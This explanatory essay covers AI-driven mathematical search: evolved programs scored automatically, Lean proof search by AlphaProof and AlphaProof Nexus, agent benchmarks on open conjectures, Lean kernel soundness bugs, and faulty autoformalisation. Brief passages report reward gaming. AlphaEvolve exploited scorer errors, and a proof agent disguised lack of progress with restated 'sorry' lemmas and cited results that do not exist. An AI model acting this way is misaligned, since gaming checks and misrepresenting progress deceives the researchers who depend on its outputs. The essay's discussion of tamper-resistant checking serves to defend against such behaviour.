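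This approach also suits algorithms whose performance can be measured. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a rule that does this only when the item fits tightly, and otherwise tends to leave a larger gap that later items can use. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, the common rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule 0.03% more. These results on particular test data don't guarantee worst-case performance. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in a similar way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now recommends the system especially for NP-hard optimisation problems, and asks customers for working code and the measures to improve.

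Nearly all early candidates fail, but a smooth score lets the search use them to improve. For the arrangement of 593 balls, Georgiev and colleagues added up how far each pair of balls overlapped. Moving one ball slightly changes the total slightly, so the search can keep reducing it. When the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that a valid arrangement existed very close by.

They saw the same benefit with a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another. A score that counts the touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to a faster and more successful search.

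Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. They contrast it with a logic problem where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, so the number satisfied is a natural score.

### Why a better construction is not a proof that it is best

The arrangement of 593 balls proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. It doesn't settle whether 594 is possible, and the best proven upper limit is 868. Proving that an arrangement is optimal requires ruling out every better one, which can't be done by scoring arrangements one at a time.

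When a search stops improving, that isn't good evidence that it has found the best possible answer. Mathematicians conjectured for some time that the Hardy–Littlewood constant was 3/2, but its true value is about 1.5675. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a general formula, it quickly reached 3/2 and then made no progress without hints. Anyone who didn't know the true value might have taken this as support for the conjecture.

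AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as described in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). A complete solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

Sometimes a construction can also establish the opposite bound. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on how densely balls can fill space. AlphaEvolve searched for such functions and improved on Cohn and Elkies's original bounds in some higher dimensions, but it didn't set new records. In 8 and 24 dimensions, the best possible function gives a bound equal to the density of a known packing, so that packing is the densest possible. In most other dimensions, mathematicians don't expect this method to determine the maximum density.

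AlphaEvolve's constructions for infinitely many primes needed proofs too. Some of them were Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space where the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points whenever *p* leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Google DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think derived the formula and a proof, the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

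### How much the search contributes

AlphaEvolve's success led to several open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It also beat the open systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with the same budget. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists more of these systems, including EvoX, which adapts its search procedure as it runs.

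*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), one of the newest successors, changes the information the scorer returns. It deals with programs made of many interacting parts, and its system tells the language model which part changed and which measurements moved as a result. On ten of twelve datasets, the system reached the final score of an earlier system, AdaEvolve, after a median of 31 of 100 iterations. Tests with features removed showed that the extra measurements and the information about parts both contributed. The tasks aren't mathematical, but the result supports Keles's point that a check is more useful when it gives more information.

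It is harder to say how much of the success comes from the language model and how much from the evolutionary search. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a simple autocorrelation problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was much cheaper overall and could beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More searching can make up for a weaker model on some problems but not on others. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

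*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared simple methods with a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. In every setting, at least one simple method did as well as or better than the evolutionary system. How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method, because the setup determines which programs the search can reach and how good the best of them are. This fits the experience of Georgiev and colleagues, who got much better results once they asked for search programs instead of finished functions.

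Many published gains have not been compared with random search on an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had made this comparison. It also cites experiments by Oved and colleagues in which the ranking of strategies could reverse when the budget changed. A report that one evolutionary method beats another may therefore hold only for the budget tested.

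These results weaken the case for islands and other elaborate selection methods, but not for the scorer, which even the simple methods need.

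## Searching for proofs with a formal proof checker

FunSearch's developers recognised that an unfinished proof is hard to score, but a computer can check every step of a finished proof written in a formal language. Most AI systems that search for formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013.

### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type whose values are its proofs, so a false statement is a type with no values. Proving a theorem means constructing a value, or *term*, of the right type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

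Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the example "if P and Q, then Q and P". The term that proves it is a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Long terms are tedious to write by hand, so people usually write *tactics*, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. Here is a three-line tactic proof of the same theorem, below its statement:

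```lean
theorem flip_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`h` is the assumption that P and Q both hold. Lean starts with one goal, Q ∧ P, and `constructor` splits it into two, Q and then P. `h.right`, the second half of `h`, is a proof of Q, so it closes the first goal. `h.left` closes the second, which leaves no goals and completes the proof.

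If the second line were `exact h.left` instead, Lean would reject it with a message that `h.left` is a proof of P where the goal requires a proof of Q. This is the same kind of mistake as passing text to a function that takes a number, and Lean detects it in the same way.

Once the tactics have built a complete term, Lean's small kernel checks it from scratch. Tactics can have bugs and language models can write faulty proofs, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid term they produce. In case the kernel has a bug, the team behind Lean invites other programmers to write independent kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels shows that at least one has an error.

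Two other features matter for AI systems. The command `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so an author can check the outline of a proof before filling in the gaps. A proof can also cite any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have built. By June 2026, Mathlib held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors.

### AlphaProof

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together reached the level of a silver medallist at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Other systems have since outperformed AlphaProof, but it remains the clearest example of a system that learned to prove theorems mostly from having a proof checker accept or reject its attempts.

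Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a one-player game in which the position is the list of open goals and each move is a tactic. For each position, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program runs the suggested tactics in Lean, which returns the new goals, and searches mostly from the positions with the fewest estimated tactics remaining. When a tactic splits one goal into several, the program uses the estimate for the hardest one, since the proof needs all of them.

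The network first learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. To go beyond imitation, it needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of these may not have matched the originals, but this hardly mattered for training because the network could still practice on them. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, choosing at random, and the network learned from both proofs and disproofs, so false statements were useful too. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

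As described earlier, a system trained with a checker learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. For hard problems, AlphaProof gets around this by using a language model to write a great many variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof practises on these until it can solve the original. The table shows the share of problems it solved with increasing amounts of computation. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates. The IMO problems exclude geometry, which Mathlib did not cover well enough.

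| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solves about twice as many problems. AlphaProof eventually solved more than 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

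At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof tried five of the six problems and solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then spent two to three days training on variants of each problem it solved, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

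### Formal and informal provers in competitions

The 2025 competitions allow a rough comparison between searching in Lean and searching in ordinary language. Lee (2026), in *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization*, reports that Gemini Deep Think and an internal OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO with natural-language proofs. Harmonic's Aristotle and a system called Seed-Prover did equally well in Lean. All four failed on the sixth problem, the tiling problem for which AlphaEvolve later found the arrangement but no proof. The comparison leaves out how much time and computation each system used. (Lee works for the University of California, Berkeley, and for Axiom, a company that builds a prover of its own.)

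*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, though Lee notes that AxiomProver finished only eight within the contest's time limit.

These systems matched the informal ones even though they had to write every step in Lean. But competition problems suit Lean well, because their statements use elementary ideas that Mathlib covers and their proofs are fairly short.

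### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) applies formal proof search to open problems. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may edit. When the question is whether a statement is true, the system may also edit the answer, so it can either prove or disprove the statement.

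The researchers built four agents. The basic agent is a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean compiles it, and error messages go back to the model. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model writes notes in the file about what it learned, and the next session starts from there. A second agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or neither. A third keeps a shared population of unfinished proofs and evolves them as AlphaEvolve evolves programs. The fourth, the full agent, combines all these methods.

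The evolutionary search needs to score unfinished proofs, but Lean can check only whether a file compiles and whether gaps remain. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares seven unfinished proofs at a time and ranks them by how plausible, clear and novel they look. These rankings are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The search then usually continues from highly rated proofs, with a bonus for those it has explored less. The model's rankings can be wrong, but they only guide the search, which ends only when Lean verifies a complete proof.

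The team ran the full agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by February 2026. The catalogue of these problems has more than 1,200 entries. The agent proved or refuted nine statements, or 2.5%, which come from seven numbered entries. Two of the nine are variants of the main question. Experts on the team confirmed that the Lean versions matched the originals.

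One of the nine, for example, concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. In 1970, Erdős and Sárközy asked whether such a set could be fairly dense, with at least some fixed multiple of √*N* elements up to every large *N*. The agent built one from widely spaced blocks of numbers and gave each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of that block's prime, and every number in later blocks leaves remainder 1 when divided by it.

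Take *a* from one block, and larger elements *b* and *c*. If at least one of them lies in a later block, *b* + *c* leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by the prime, so it is not a multiple of the prime and therefore not a multiple of *a*. If all three lie in the same block, they differ by at most 10%, so *b* + *c* is more than 2*a* and at most 2.2*a*, and *a* does not divide it. The rest of the proof consists of choosing block sizes that make the set dense enough.

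The agent's version is slightly longer because it also ensures that no three numbers in a block are evenly spaced. This is unnecessary, since *b* and *c* are both larger than *a*, but a kernel doesn't reject a proof for having unnecessary steps.

The agent also settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and answered a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. For a problem in optimisation, the researchers let it edit an algorithm's schedule of step sizes as well as the proof. It found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster than anyone had shown before.

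Each Erdős solution cost a few hundred dollars in computation. That figure excludes the 344 failures, which anyone trying to repeat the result would also have to pay for.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved every one. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none, and the basic agent with smaller Gemini models also solved none. A strong language model therefore seems to have been essential, while the evolutionary machinery seems to have been useful for only a few problems. However, the comparison is biased toward the full agent, because the researchers chose problems it had solved and so left out any that only a simpler agent could solve.

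### Simpler agents on the same conjectures

Three months later, Epoch AI's *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested simple agents on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. Each agent had a command line, a text editor, Lean, some mathematical software and up to $50 to spend per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus.

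Adamczewski takes this as evidence that it may be better to give a model simple tools than to prescribe how it should work. That fits the result for the basic Nexus agent. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were two to three months newer than the model in AlphaProof Nexus, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the newer models from the effect of the simple tools.

More elaborate agents did no better on a random sample of 100 conjectures, and neither did agents with access to 476,000 mathematics papers. But each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the sample, the best result so far.

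Claude Opus 4.8's successes cost an average of $10 each. But if each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the whole run cost nearly $19,000, or about $127 per success.

Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. For questions that mathematicians have worked on, the 2.5% success rate on the Erdős problems is probably a better guide than the 30% rate here. Adamczewski also did not check whether each Lean statement matched the original conjecture, and a misstated conjecture is often easier to settle.

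### What a kernel adds to a search

Repeated sampling is risky with ordinary tests, but a proof checker's kernel removes almost all of that risk. Even if a model finds a valid proof only once in a million attempts, the proof that passes is as trustworthy as one that passed on the first attempt. A system can therefore try as often as its budget allows, and nobody needs to read the failed attempts.

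As with proofs about programs, this holds only if the agent can't tamper with the theorem or the checker. In Adamczewski's set-up, only the text of the proof leaves the agent's environment. A second environment compiles the proof, and a third compares the result with a clean copy of the theorem and rejects any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

A checker also helps people and models work on part of an argument without understanding all of it. In 2020, Peter Scholze challenged mathematicians to formalise a theorem of his that he had some doubts about. Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof, and Lean's developers say the team did this without fully understanding it. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found its unfinished proofs useful because they could concentrate on the gaps and trust the rest.

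### What a kernel leaves to the searcher

The kernel rejects invalid steps, but most valid steps are useless. If Lean would accept any of 50 tactics at each point and the shortest proof has ten steps, there are about 10¹⁷ sequences to try. A good network that narrows the choice to three tactics each time leaves fewer than 60,000. Tactics that replace several steps also help by shortening the sequence.

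Lean doesn't measure how close a proof is to completion either, and counting the gaps can be badly misleading. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated attempts at problems that the full agent had failed to solve. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked it `sorry`. Such a file compiles with only one gap but is no closer to a proof. Telling the agent not to do this had no effect. In other cases, it left a gap for a result that it cited as already in the literature, but the result didn't exist. Lean didn't accept these files as proofs, but its output didn't show that the agent was making no progress.

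The searcher also has to choose good lemmas. One of the nine Erdős problems concerns sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in a certain technical sense. The agent guessed that they don't and sent four lemmas to AlphaProof, which proved three. The fourth contained the main difficulty. Gemini assessed it as too large and split it into one lemma about finding powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal and another about the gaps between sums at those sizes. AlphaProof then proved everything. Nothing in the earlier failed attempt had indicated that nearly equal powers were the right thing to look for.

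Mathlib's coverage also limits the search. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mainly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed. A system can sometimes work around a missing theorem. Lee describes a result about prime numbers for which AxiomProver needed the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which Mathlib lacked. One run proved the theorem, and another proved only the consequence it needed. Filling the gap is harder when a whole theory is missing, as class field theory was for the unit-distance counterexample. If definitions are missing too, a system may be unable even to state the problem until somebody writes them.

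Even with a complete library and a perfect kernel, some proofs may be too long to find. In principle, a computer could try every possible text in order of length until the kernel accepted one, but even the shortest proof of a short theorem can be very long. In any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, whatever limit a computer can calculate from a statement's length, some provable statement has no proof that short. Otherwise, a computer could determine whether any statement has a proof by testing every text up to the limit, and work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can do this for such a system. Other statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and a search for either would never end. Nobody knows how many famous open problems, if any, are like this.

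### Formal and informal search on research problems

No comparison on research problems is as direct as the one for the 2025 IMO. A fair test would give the same model the same open problems with and without Lean, but all four Nexus agents and all of Adamczewski's used Lean. In such a test, someone would have to read every proof produced without Lean, which is work that Lean saves.

Two papers on Erdős problems give some idea of the extra work that a formal search involves. AI systems had found their central results in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that later translated both papers into Lean, with 258 lemmas and theorems in all. Another system, Aristotle, failed on both after tens of hours, even though it was given the finished arguments. One paper needed 8,513 lines of Lean. A system that searched only in Lean would have had to write something similar before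 the kernel could confirm that its idea worked.

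## Whether a formal proof proves what was meant

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof follows from the axioms, but it can't certify that the theorem in the file is the one a mathematician intended, or that the formal proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper. These gaps mattered less when the person who wrote the Lean code also understood the mathematics. In *autoformalisation*, an AI system translates statements or proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and it is possible that nobody has read most of the code.

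### Bugs in the kernel and around it

Even the guarantee of validity needed repairs in 2026. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, which should have no proof, can then get it to accept a proof of any statement.

According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found a way to do this in July with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The trick required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed. It did not work against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Such a tool checks the theorem and the axioms, as Adamczewski's set-up does. Rute (2025) had called for such a tool on the Lean community's forum, and wanted people to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

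Six days after the first fix, Lean released another, for a bug that Ramana Kumar found in how the kernel handles certain nested data types. This bug could be exploited even against comparator. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the same bug, but an older version had a different one, and Kumar built a single false proof that exploited both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the official kernel never checked one expression in the proof, and that old versions of nanoda accepted that expression.

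Two independent kernels are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but Kumar's proof needed only one mistake in each, and the two could be different. Finding two bugs that work together is still much harder than finding one, so a second kernel is worth running as long as both are up to date.

People are unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but a system that keeps whatever the kernel accepts could produce one. AlphaEvolve exploited numerical errors in its scorers without anyone asking it to.

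People can also be misled when the kernel is working properly. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The code extracted a one-byte piece of a text, starting far past its end. By Lean's logical definition, the result is an empty text, but the compiled version of the same function returned the whole text. The `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on compiled code, so Lean could prove that the piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

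`native_decide` adds an axiom that lets the proof rely on compiled code. Typing `#print axioms` after the theorem lists every axiom the proof depends on, and here the list had four entries instead of the standard three. A reader who looked only for the editor's blue tick might have been fooled, but checking this list would have prevented that.

### Statements that mean something else

A valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib's definitions fill awkward cases with conventional values. Lean accepts both of these:

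```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

Subtraction in the natural numbers stops at zero, and division by zero gives zero. Neither convention causes a contradiction, because theorems about subtraction and division include the conditions they need. But a translator who forgets these conventions can easily change the meaning of a statement.

For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which is still open, is that for every *n* ≥ 2, the fraction 4/*n* is a sum of three fractions 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z* with positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. This translation looks right:

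```lean
theorem straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

Every number here is a natural number, so Lean rounds each quotient down to a natural number. For *n* > 4, the left side is 0, and *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 makes the right side 0 + 0 + 0. The cases *n* = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. A prover would solve this in seconds, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof. Telling Lean to divide in the rational numbers fixes the statement.

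The error can also be in a definition, far from the theorem that uses it. Around the start of 2026, a Lean user examined a project whose definition of a "solution" allowed an empty domain. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) had just opened a discussion of how to judge such projects. He had noticed that amateurs were beginning to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct, and that mathematicians who didn't know Lean well were using AI to translate their own arguments into it.

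### Erdős problem 124

Even when the translation is accurate, the theorem may not be the one people cared about. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with a list of whole-number bases *d*, each at least 3, whose values of 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

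If 1 counts as a power of every base, this is easy. Write all the powers in increasing order:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Brown's criterion, a known result, applies to any increasing list that starts with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. To check this condition, let *x* be the next term. For each base *d*, let *d*^*m* be the first power not yet used, which is at least *x*. The earlier powers of *d* add up to (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires.

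In the harder version, the sums may use only powers beyond a chosen point, so 1 isn't available and the argument fails at the first step. Bloom explained the difference in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder question in a 1996 paper, and Erdős alone asked the easier one in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom suspects that Erdős may have written it down wrongly. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, also thinks that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which nobody noticed until Aristotle found its proof.

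The Lean statement matched something Erdős had written, so comparing it with his words would not have revealed a problem. Finding the problem took somebody who knew the earlier paper. Bloom adds that "open for 30 years" doesn't mean anyone had tried the problem for 30 years.

He later helped build *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), a test that leaves out most easy problems of this kind. It uses 68 conjectures that he selected from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled 3%, or about two.

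### How often autoformalisation goes wrong

An error rate for autoformalisation means little if it measures only whether Lean accepts the output. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects the reactions of Lean users who read some of the code. For one book, Meta reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at an algebraic geometry book with a reported rate of about 60%, and found that the system had apparently succeeded only on material already in Mathlib.

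These forum comments cover two books and aren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. But they show that a reported success rate can be far from accurate. Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, and those checks evidently passed a lot of bad work. GPT-5.5 wrote about half of the VeriContest specifications correctly, which is a firmer figure, but it concerns short programs.

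### When the Lean proof takes another route

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly concerned that a Lean proof may not follow the written argument it is supposed to verify. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, a person supplies a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and the system must produce a Lean proof of that statement. It succeeds if Lean accepts the proof without gaps or extra axioms. In the second, the system must translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning.

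They illustrate the difference with the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this based on the factorisation

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. They asked the model for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and used that instead. Lean was right to accept the proof, because the theorem is true, but this doesn't confirm the original argument.

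The formal proof can differ from the written one because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in that process compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the model can only succeed by departing from it. This can be useful, but the reader then has to find out what changed. For Erdős problem 650, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a draft with a gap in one argument, and Aristotle filled the gap while producing a complete Lean proof.

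### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The same thing happened with a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, giving a solution in which a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound. An internal system produced a written proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

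Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns the equation *Nφ* = *F* on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), where *N* is the derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution *φ* and its derivatives up to order *m* using derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorems in the Lean code require derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5, so they are weaker.

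The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both versions split *F* into waves of frequency *k*, and both have to show that a sum over all frequencies is finite. In the paper's version:

- *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* make the wave of frequency *k* at most about (1 + |*k*|) to the power −(*m* + 4);
- solving the equation can multiply it by about 1 + |*k*|;
- taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by at most about |*k*|^*m*.

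This leaves (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean code uses a power of −4 instead, which requires one more derivative. Lean did not check the paper's calculation, but it is short enough to check by hand and looks sound.

The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions with the same data have the same velocity, the paper bounds an integral that involves the pressure in a shell around a ball of radius *R*. Let *B* measure the difference between the two velocities near the ball, and let *A* measure the gradient of that difference. With *C* standing for a constant, the paper's bound is

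(*C*/*R*) [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)],

while the Lean code proves

*C* [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)].

The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on *A*, and the paper has no inequality that would remove this dependence. The paper's proof cites a theorem from the literature about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only a simpler property of these operators, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, together with an additional inequality that involves the gradient. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's holds at almost every time.

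Bastounis and colleagues accept that these discrepancies do not show that the Lean theorem is false. They also do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that it needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

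That reply seems plausible, and it is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether smooth flows can break down. It is less helpful to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because only the paper supports the version with *m* + 4 derivatives. It is also less helpful to someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true. A mistake in the paper could go unnoticed for a long time if readers assumed that Lean had ruled it out.

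One way to avoid the mismatch is to write the paper from the Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) did this with a proof by Aristotle. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to check the translation back into ordinary language. That is true, but readers have only one argument to follow and can look up any step they doubt in the code.

### What the ambiguity theorem implies

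Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem which, in their informal summary, makes faithful autoformalisation harder than any computational problem. Their example is a textbook that takes a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. The book then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial if *r* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then there is no smallest *n* without one, and the remark is about nothing. A faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

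To decide which case applies, a computer could start with a single value of *n* and search for a solution. It will find one if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends. Deciding in advance whether it will end is as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general. Suppose a magical device could answer every question of this type. A translator could ask it about *n* = 0, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first value without a solution. If every value has a solution, the translator would never stop. The theorem shows that no cleverer method works in all cases once there are at least nine unknowns besides *n*. Adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the problem harder still, without limit.

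Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because of the conventional values described earlier. If *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, setting *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 always solves the equation, so the book's *n* does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set, `sInf`, returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers. A translation that uses `sInf` sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the algebra.

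The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong. A practical translator can ask the author or say that it doesn't know. It can also translate the remark as "if such an *n* exists, then …", or use `Nat.find`, another Mathlib function for the smallest number with a property, which requires a proof that such a number exists. Mathematicians have no general method for such questions either. They usually manage without one because an author who refers to the smallest number of some kind is expected to show that there is one.

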